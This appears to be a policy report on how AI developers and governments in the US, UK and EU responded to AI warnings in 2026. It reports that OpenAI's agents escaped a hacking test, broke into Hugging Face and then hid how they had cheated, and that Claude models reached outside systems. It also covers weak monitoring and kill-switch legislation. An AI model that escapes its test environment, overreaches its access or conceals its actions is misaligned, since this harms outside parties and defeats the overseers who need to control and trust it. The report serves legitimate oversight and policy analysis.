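Readers can't easily tell from such a report how common these fears are. If only 2% of a company's 5,000 employees held a view, a journalist could still interview 100 people who shared it, and worried staff have more reason to talk than their colleagues. An anonymous survey of all technical staff, repeated every few months with the same questions, would be much more informative. It would also let staff warn directors without having to risk their jobs.

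### How companies treat outside reviewers

Anthropic regularly publishes reports on the risk of catastrophe from its models and lets METR review parts of them. METR (2026) examined a section of the February report about AI that automates AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that took account of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. So an outside reviewer can apparently get a company to rewrite its reasoning.

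In its next report, in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on 20 October. Its best guess was also that the risk had been low in July, but it attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

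This kind of reassurance weakens as models improve. If a model is harmless because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model needs a new assessment. METR's review appeared about three months after the period it covered, so Anthropic's newest models could already have been different. Asbestos researchers had the same difficulty when they studied factories that were changing.

METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A finding of low risk is much less reassuring if the company would probably have reached it even if the risk were higher.

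Anthropic's treatment of METR passes some of the four tests. The company gave a critic access to unpublished evidence before a disaster forced it to, and it can revise its reports. Whether it responded in time depends on what it does about the gaps in its methods before its models become more capable. Arguing its reports better would not address the cause unless Anthropic also improved its monitoring.

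### What company-written accounts can show

Company accounts are most reliable where someone else can check them. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own systems were broken into, and its records contained the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The main events in OpenAI's timeline therefore do not rest only on its word. Admissions against a company's interest are also fairly credible. OpenAI said that a team had noticed the problem in May, and it had no obvious reason to invent this.

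The decisions of OpenAI's employees are much harder to check. OpenAI does not say which team saw the message board, how many people were on that team, or whom they told. It gives times for what the agents did, sometimes to the minute, but includes only one sentence about the advice on 27 June. The company's lawyers, and experts working for them, helped with the response, and state prosecutors were already asking for evidence. Any company in that position would be careful about describing its employees' mistakes.

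The outside investigation did not fill this gap. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days that two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent at OpenAI's offices. The three read about 1,300 agent transcripts, mostly from 7 to 13 July, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages. This is strong evidence about the agents, but the investigation did not examine the behaviour of staff, and it left out the sighting in May because it covered events only from 26 June.

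Reviewers can at least tell readers whether a company has removed anything important. Wijk and colleagues wrote that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI had redacted nothing that mattered to their conclusions. Anthropic's record is less reassuring. In METR's October review, examples that the company had kept out of its public report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that some of the findings that most influenced METR's view of the risk were redacted from a later METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Someone who read only the public versions would probably have been too confident.

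Early accounts can also mislead. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that cases in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later retreated from that position, according to the critic whom Amodei was answering. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The difference affects what a legislator would do, because a misconfiguration calls for better test environments, while misaligned behaviour is also a reason to change how companies train models.

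OpenAI also released its account in stages. It disclosed the intrusion on 21 July, and two days later its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about it, Fortune (2026) reports. In early August, at a security conference whose organisers had asked it to speak, the company revealed that the activity had begun months earlier. The full report, which included the sighting in May and the decision of 27 June, came five weeks after the first disclosure. OpenAI needed some of that time to investigate, but anyone deciding in July how to respond did not know that staff had anticipated the problem.

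Companies cannot report faults they have not found. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material, had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Companies also do not normally publish cases in which an employee raised a concern and a manager stopped a test. If OpenAI's staff had stopped dozens of other tests in time, its record would look much better than the events of June suggest. The company could show whether they did by publishing how many alerts its staff received in a year, how many led to a pause and how many turned out to be false.

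An investigator would need the on-call staff's messages from that day, and interviews with them, to explain why they let the test continue. Congressional investigators had similar internal evidence from Boeing when they examined the 737 MAX.

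## What governments did about AI warnings in 2025 and 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion was the third AI problem that ministers and legislators had to deal with in 2026. The first, in January, was sexualised images from the chatbot Grok. The second came in April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was dangerously good at hacking. Several governments acted on Grok within days. The US government issued a binding order on Mythos about two months after Anthropic's warning. By early December, neither Congress nor the White House had imposed any binding requirements in response to the intrusion.

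### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and people can prompt it in public posts on his social network, X. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that users were asking Grok to undress women in photographs. That August a coalition of consumer groups asked American regulators to investigate a "spicy" setting in Grok's image and video generator.

The practice spread widely at the end of the year. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes a study by the research group AI Forensics, based on 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. In the study, 53% of the images showed people wearing very little. Of these, 81% showed people who appeared to be women and 2% people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The ages are rough because an AI model estimated them, and the study could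 not establish how many images were illegal. But it gave regulators a count, which they had not had from scattered complaints.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users. X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers. Downing Street said this merely turned making unlawful images into "a premium service", according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's X faces bans and investigations over nonconsensual bikini images* (2026) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of the year.

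Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on 12 January. British ministers also said they would bring into force the offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had passed in 2025. By 15 January X had announced that Grok would no longer put real people into revealing clothing, but Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, noted reports that morning that people in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear.

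X changed its product within ten days of hearing from Ofcom, but about eight months after the first press report. The temporary blocks were quick and easy to reverse. Ofcom had promised to treat its own case as "a matter of the highest priority", but the case was only reaching the decision stage in mid-October, nine months after it began, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its global revenue, so it has reason to make sure its decisions will survive a legal challenge. The threat of such a fine in January may also have helped victims more than the fine itself could a year later.

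### Anthropic's warning about Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release to the public because the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities could cause a cybersecurity "reckoning". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, told a reporter that her jaw dropped when she read this. The Indian Express reports that she crossed the House floor that day to speak to Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a master's degree in AI, and that the two quickly drafted a bill to require safety testing.

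Obernolte introduced their bill, the FRONTIER Act, in June. It would require developers to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing their models' safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Including internal use matters because a model can do damage before its release. But the word "imminent" could exclude early warnings, as it may have done when OpenAI decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect.

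The bill then stalled. Some members wanted to wait until after the November elections before taking on such a technical subject, and others did not want to restrict an industry that President Trump wanted to leave alone. Companies lobbied hard, and the sponsors revised the text several times. By late September, neither the FRONTIER Act nor any of the dozens of other AI safety proposals was close to a vote.

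The president could act without Congress, but he hesitated too. He cancelled a 21 May signing ceremony for an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It asked companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

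The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. The head of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualified. The order also gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which government and industry would find and repair software flaws. The clearinghouse addresses the danger more directly than the reviews do, because a repaired flaw is useless to attackers whichever model they use.

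The White House decided to share the details of its review process only with participating companies, Forlini (2026) reported in August. Officials have good reason to hide a hacking test from hackers and from developers who might train their models to pass it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials apply the same threshold to every company. Gwern's objection that people rarely agree beforehand on what would count as a warning shot applies here to everyone outside the process.

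### The export controls of June

On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or its model for the general public, Fable 5. Ten days earlier, the administration had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The rule covered Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Anthropic could not check everyone's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for all users.

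The trigger was much narrower than the April warning. Another American company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials gave the company only verbal evidence of the problem. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other companies' public models could also find. The company complied but warned that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases.

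If Anthropic was right about the evidence, the order prevented very little harm, because an attacker could have used another model. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its side. Mayer Brown, which has no apparent stake in the dispute, thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government's security concern a factual basis. It was more doubtful about the law. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and since 2009 it had repeatedly advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

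The department loosened the controls on 26 June, when it let selected American organisations use Mythos 5, and lifted them on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to conditions that included proactively looking for security problems. The order met two of the four tests of an intelligent response, because it was fast and easy to revise. It was disproportionate, because a rule about foreigners cut off every customer, including people who used the models to defend their own systems. The evidence about the bypass is still disputed, so it is unclear whether the order addressed the cause.

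The order also made it harder for other companies to refuse voluntary requests. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It had just seen a competitor lose its main products for more than two weeks.

### Congress and the July intrusion

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require large developers to keep a "kill switch" for their models. In a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they said the bill addressed the problems behind both the intrusion and the government's "awkward" use of export law against Anthropic.

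Under the bill, developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After such an incident, the homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider but would have to obey in the meantime. The rules would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop.

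The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would probably not have covered the July intrusion, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. Tom's Hardware points out that an identical event would not seem to trigger the bill's emergency power. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being structured once the agents had escaped, but arguing over this during an emergency could delay the response.

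The emergency power would probably not have covered the Anthropic case either. The incidents it lists include a model resisting shutdown, hiding what it is doing or pursuing goals its developer did not intend, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. In the Anthropic case, a person got around a safeguard and found some minor software flaws, which fits none of these descriptions.

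The mismatch arose because the sponsors had written the bill for other dangers and introduced it when people were paying attention. The printed text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Kingdon's theory predicts this, along with the risk that a ready-made proposal will not fit the problem. Congress could easily fix the definition by counting any incident in which a model leaves its test environment.

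On 31 July dozens of campaign groups and academics asked Congress to investigate the intrusion, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Anthropic had reported on 30 July that its models had also broken out of tests and reached outside systems, and Trahan responded that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system". Obernolte used the intrusion to argue for more money for the government's AI testing centre. Lieu said in August that Congress needed to pass his bill that year.

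Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September. The same day, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that Congress had a poor record of following up its own work on AI. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate group had recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and making it safe, and little came of it.

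Hawley held a hearing on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that about 700 of the agents had taken part in compromising Hugging Face, and that agents had then spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on their test. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, said, "These are our warning shots."

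Hawley favoured making developers pay for the damage their systems cause. This would change a company's incentives without requiring Congress to decide which precautions are best. In the earlier example, it would lower the company's threshold for acting from 20% to 2%, the same as society's. Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy have proposed a law that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. But liability works badly when losses are too large for any company to pay, or when victims cannot prove which model harmed them.

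Another witness said an AI system had guided an attacker towards the controls of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords, a precaution that required no new law. Many smaller American utilities lack the staff and money to watch their networks properly, the witness said, so funding basic security could prevent some AI-assisted attacks while Congress debates the models.

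### The September accord

On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump said he would "never stifle" the growth of AI. Later that day, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the voluntary accord described earlier. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

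The accord was still a change of position for this administration. Trump had previously dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax", and his former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience". Now Trump was endorsing outside auditors, and according to the text, it might make sense to turn the promises into law later. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new rules while answering public concern. The elections were five weeks away, and in a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters had said they preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI.

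The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the six companies. Each company agreed to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the same date. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Unexpected access of this kind was broadly what went wrong in July.

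The accord therefore addresses the cause better than the kill switch bill does, but nobody can enforce it. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet every December deadline by appointing some staff, signing a contract and publishing a plan. GAO's implementation rate has the same weakness, because it counts actions rather than results. To find out whether the accord works, outsiders would need to see what the auditors found and what the companies then changed.

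The signing came 70 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the first deadlines fall 163 days after the disclosure. That is fast for the federal government, but less impressive given that AI can change substantially in five months.

### Rules in Europe and promises abroad

The European Union already had its AI Act when the intrusion happened, but the law was of little help because it generally exempts research and testing before a developer releases a model in Europe. The intrusion therefore fell into what The Indian Express calls "a murky area for enforcement". Lawmakers in Brussels and the sponsors of the kill switch bill had made a similar assumption, that the danger begins when a product reaches customers, but OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack.

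European regulators have strong legal powers over released models. They can demand information, order fixes, ban a model across the EU and fine a company up to 7% of its annual revenue. But the EU has postponed some of the AI Act's main rules on high-risk uses, partly because it fears falling further behind the United States and China. It appointed the act's 60-member scientific panel only in June 2026, two years after passing the law, and the Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people. Gabriele Mazzini, a lead author of the act who has since left the Commission, said that officials had wanted to pass the law first and "think about implementation later".

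Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, discussed AI with senior officials on 4 September. They considered whether to tighten the rules, and whether doing so would hurt Europe if other countries did not follow. They reached no conclusion.

International talks produced even fewer binding commitments. At the UN General Assembly in September, many leaders agreed on the need to address AI's dangers, but Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control it. That month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but they did not agree on safety standards. On 9 November six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". It sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and neither the United States nor China signed it, according to The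 Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026).

AI has no equivalent of the agency that quickly drafted two conventions after Chernobyl, and the intrusion spread nothing across borders that people could measure or fear as they did the fallout.

### The elections and the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.

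That figure is weak evidence that voters want safety rules for frontier AI. The question combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity prices and pollution, and voters approved about 40 ballot measures against data centres on the same day. Other polls asked about AI more directly, and in September 64% of Americans thought it was developing too fast, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Healy and Malhotra found that voters did not reward politicians for preventing natural disasters, so it would be a change if voters began to reward them for preventing AI disasters.

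In early December lawmakers still had not agreed on what a federal safety law should include. They disagreed about whether it should override state rules and whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Some incoming House committee chairs were lobbying against a special AI panel because it would take work away from them.

Lawmakers have several proposals for the new Congress, which meets in January. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws and would require companies to disclose and audit their use of AI to build better AI. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Lieu plans to push his kill switch bill again. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. More than two dozen House members from both parties have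 formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI incidents as they happen.

The Democrats don't have large enough majorities to make any of this law by themselves. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join all 56 Democrats. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two thirds of both houses. With every member voting, the Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Jones and Baumgartner call these obstacles friction, and a change of majority reduces only some of them.

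The AI measure closest to passing at the end of November had little to do with these warnings. A scandal over possible Chinese influence at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, led members of both parties to seek stricter limits on chip exports in the annual defence bill. They drew on bills already before Congress, so the proposals, like the kill switch bill, were ready before the event that gave them momentum.

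### Why the responses differed

| | Grok images | Mythos | July intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Many women and some children | None when Anthropic gave its warning | A company, with little visible harm to the public |
| Existing law | Laws on online safety and intimate images | Export law, in a use nobody had tried before | Mostly outside the AI Act; unclear in the United States |
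| Clear blame | Shared between users and X | Disputed | OpenAI accepted that its agents were responsible |
| Cost of a remedy to industry | Low: restrict one feature | High: withdraw leading products | Low for audits, high for limits on training |
| Strongest official response by early December | Temporary blocks and a formal investigation | 18 days of export controls | A voluntary accord |

Governments did least about the intrusion, even though OpenAI admitted that its agents had carried it out, so clear blame does not explain how much governments did. Visible victims help explain the speed of the response to Grok, but officials imposed the export controls without any known victim. Cost to industry does not explain the differences either, since the export controls cost industry more than any other response.

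Of the four factors, existing law best matches the outcomes. Governments took binding action where an official could use or stretch a power they already had, without waiting for a legislature. The commerce secretary could act by letter, but Trahan needed the support of both houses of Congress and a president who opposed regulation. With only three problems, though, this match could easily be luck. If each factor had been present or absent at random in each case, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the four matched the outcomes perfectly.

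### The case for restraint

Supporters of regulatory restraint first cite competition. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," Joni Ernst, a Republican senator from Iowa, said at Hawley's hearing. Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, also worried that the United States would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone. On this view, if American companies lose their lead, the most powerful models will come from a country where American regulators have no say. President Emmanuel Macron of France has similarly warned that Europe could end up with the best rules in the world and no AI companies to apply them to.

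Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, questioned why China's government, which tightly restricts the internet and social media, would let rogue AI agents operate unchecked in its own economy. China has some AI rules, but many concern what chatbots may say, and its companies are developing the technology quickly. Gallego's argument is a reason to think China would accept limits on dangerous agents, but it does not show that China would slow its AI development.

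The competition argument is much stronger against some measures than others. A long halt to training could cause American companies to lose their lead, while incident reports and outside audits would reduce it very little. The 90-day review in the first draft of Trump's order would have delayed a model's release by at most three months, and the company could have kept working on its next model in the meantime. The delay would still have postponed some of the revenue that pays for research. In the cost-loss rule, competition with China raises C for nearly every measure, but C was tiny to begin with for some of them.

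Others argue that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. The EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had to rework it when general-purpose models appeared. Valérie Hayer, a member of the European Parliament, said that when Parliament adopted it in 2024 "we couldn't even conceive of what AI is now able to do". The kill switch bill also supports this view. If Congress had passed it in the week of OpenAI's disclosure, the law probably would not have covered the incident that prompted it.

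Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that they could not wait years for a complete system of AI law. He said existing laws might cover the intrusion, but the courts would produce a lot of confusing decisions along the way. Some safety experts add that oversight will become harder to impose as AI spreads. If they are right, waiting for better information will leave the government with fewer choices.

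The events of June also weaken the case for leaving the law unchanged. Congress had held back from legislating, but the government still took two leading products away from every customer, under an old law and without publishing its evidence. Anthropic, which lost the most, wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, provided a statute sets out a fair and open process. Lieu makes the same argument in an opinion piece, writing that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure".

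### How the earlier predictions did

| View | What happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Baumgartner | Hearings, bills and statements, but no federal safety law | Supported |
| Kingdon | The kill switch bill and Britain's image offence predated their triggers; the FRONTIER Act did not | Mostly supported |
| Birkland | Visible victims brought quick enforcement, but so did a reported bypass with no known victims | Mixed |
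| Schubert | Governments moved fastest on a visible harm, but there is no earlier forecast to compare this with | Unclear |
| The optimistic forecast of 2023 | Models improved while the EU delayed rules and Washington relied on promises | Not supported at federal level |
| Gwern | Developers, critics and officials agreed that July was a warning but disagreed about the bypass in June | Mixed |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No binding federal action after July, but brief controls on two leading models in June | Mostly supported |
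| Tetlock's sceptics | No new estimates from the same people | Not tested |

An OpenAI spokesperson called the intrusion a warning about the risks of more capable AI, and senators from both parties agreed. Attention grew as further incidents came to light. This response counts against Gwern's prediction that early escapes by AI would look clumsy and that people would shrug them off. People disagreed mainly about the remedy, which Gwern's argument does not address. His account fits the June dispute better, although in that case the government saw a serious danger in what the developer considered a minor flaw.

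Yudkowsky and Soares expected a shock to lead to action on something other than superintelligence. Consistent with this, the bills that gained the most support concerned hacking, shutdown and audits. Sanders and Casar's proposal is an exception, but it has not become law. The optimists of 2023 can cite binding laws passed in several states, and their forecast runs until 2035.

A few months is a short test for any of these views. Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill, and by 4 December 2026 only four and a half months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Suppose that in July there was a 50% chance that Congress would eventually respond with a law, and that any such law was equally likely to pass at any time in the next 18 months. Even if a law was coming, there would be a 75% chance that it had not passed by early December. Its absence so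 far should therefore raise the probability that Congress will never pass one only from 50% to about 57%.

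## Triggers and duties to respond set in advance

In 2026 governments took binding action on AI mostly where an official already had a suitable power. The main proposed remedy is to create such powers and duties in advance, specifying which findings require action, who must act and what they must do. People can then debate the thresholds when no product launch depends on the outcome. This would also address Gwern's objection that people rarely agree beforehand on what would count as a warning shot.

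### A duty to answer

The mildest design only obliges an institution to reply. A watchdog sends its finding to a named person, who has a fixed time to say in writing what the institution will do and by when, or why it will do nothing. The watchdog then publishes the finding and the reply. Because the recipient can still refuse to act, the duty imposes very little burden, so it makes sense under the cost-loss rule even for weak warnings.

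The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed a duty of this kind. It required GAO to study a rule for dealing with weak banks, and a council of financial regulators to report on what they had done in response, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The council did report. The 56-day deadline for responding to British coroners' reports has been less successful. More than a quarter of the reports have no published response, and nothing happens automatically when the deadline passes. A stronger rule would send unanswered findings directly to the board or the minister.

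In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises that if staff report that the company may have broken its own safety policy, it will investigate promptly, document its findings and update the board every quarter. The promise to investigate promptly sets no fixed deadline, but the quarterly update comes close to one.

A duty to respond might have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when on-call staff found the agents' message board and let the hacking test continue. If staff had been required to report the finding to a named security leader, and that leader had been required to give a written reason for continuing, the leaders who dealt with the crash in July would probably have known about the message board. They might still have let the test continue.

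### A duty to report incidents

A reporting law requires the company to report its own incidents. The law defines an incident, sets a deadline counted from when the company learns of one, and names an authority to receive the report. Someone at that authority then has to judge how serious the incident is and decide what to do.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives large AI developers 15 days to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from 1 January 2027. The European Union's code of practice sets deadlines by severity, with two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure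 and five for serious cybersecurity breaches.

These differences could matter a great deal. Suppose a reporting law covered agents that reach the internet without permission, and the reporting period had started on 27 June. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, 11 days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, during the break-in. But lawyers could dispute whether an escape that had not yet hurt anyone was a reportable incident.

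An early report helps only if the recipient can act on it. The laws in California and New York mainly require openness. Developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report incidents, and the state can fine them if they don't. A company that reports on time has met the reporting duty even if it keeps the model running. State officials can ask questions and warn others, but these laws do not let them decide whether the model keeps running.

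The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for repeat violations. The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom $1 million is less than a day's revenue.

Mehta (2026) points out in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that neither the federal Commerce Department's export control bureau nor its AI testing centre can require companies to report AI incidents or enforce a response. European regulators are better placed because they can order fixes to a released model or ban it.

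From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor can find a problem that the company missed or chose not to report. But a developer may release several models between audits, so an annual audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to catching a particular danger in time.

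### An automatic measure for weak banks

The third design limits officials' discretion by requiring them to take a specified measure once an indicator crosses a set threshold. American bank supervision has the longest record with this approach.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991) examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors or their insurer do. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with banks. In about half the cases, neither the capital nor the underlying problem improved. Banks were more likely to improve when supervisors used the strongest measures available. GAO proposed a "tripwire system" that would tie forceful action to specific unsafe practices.

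Congress passed a law later that year requiring "prompt corrective action", but it tied the compulsory measures mainly to capital, not to unsafe practices. The table shows the thresholds as of 2011 for the simplest of several ratios, capital divided by total assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | No special measures |
| Adequately capitalised | 4% to 5% | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
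| Undercapitalised | Below 4% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Stricter measures, such as replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | 2% or less, on a narrower definition of capital | Supervisors must generally close the bank within 90 days |

The financial crisis was the first serious test of these rules. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the bottom three categories. Of these, 270 failed, each causing a loss to the deposit insurance fund. Only 30 were back in reasonable health at the end of the period, and most of the rest were still in trouble.

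GAO compared the 270 banks with 25 that failed without first falling into those categories. The typical loss was almost the same, at 27.7% of a bank's assets for the 270 and 29.1% for the 25. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO found that losses were 1 to 3 percentage points lower under prompt corrective action, but the difference could be due to chance.

The main reason was that a bank's capital doesn't fall until the bank records its losses. A bank with assets of 100 and capital of 6, for example, is well capitalised. If borrowers stop repaying loans worth 10, and the bank will eventually recover only half, its capital ratio stays at 6% until it records the loss. When it writes off 5, it has capital of 1 and assets of 95, a ratio of about 1%. The bank goes from the best category to the worst in one step, so the measures meant for the categories in between never apply. Nearly half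 of the 270 banks failed after no more than two quarters in the bottom three categories.

Other signs appeared much earlier. Unpaid loans grew faster at the banks that later failed than at healthy ones from 2006 onwards, although most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Supervisors had kept more than 80% of the failed banks on a watch list, on average for more than a year. But they could choose whether to act on those earlier signs, and they often did nothing or acted only in the last days before a bank crossed the capital line or failed.

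The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) likewise concluded that regulators had applied the rule properly but that a framework based on capital had inherent limits. The compulsory part therefore worked largely as written but started too late. Until then, supervisors had the same discretion that had worked badly in the 1980s.

GAO's comparison may underestimate what the rule achieved. Officials said that many banks kept extra capital to stay well above the thresholds. Some of those banks may have survived because of it, a benefit that a comparison of failed banks cannot detect. State regulators also found it easier to close a bank when the law required it, because they often faced heavy pressure to give the bank more time. With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO could also easily have missed a modest effect on losses.

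GAO recommended that regulators consider earlier triggers, and 23 of the 29 experts it surveyed agreed that the rule needed changing. But an earlier trigger would raise more false alarms. GAO built a statistical model from several indicators and applied it to data from early 2008. The model gave banks that were about to fail an average risk of failure within a year of roughly 20%, and healthy banks 3%. If those estimates were accurate, a rule that acted on every bank with a 20% risk would intervene in four banks that would have survived for each one that would have failed. Requiring such a bank to raise capital might still be worthwhile, but closing it would not.

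After the crisis, regulators told GAO that they had begun to track more closely whether banks followed examiners' recommendations. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings suggest that tracking was not enough without a rule about what regulators should do when findings stay open.

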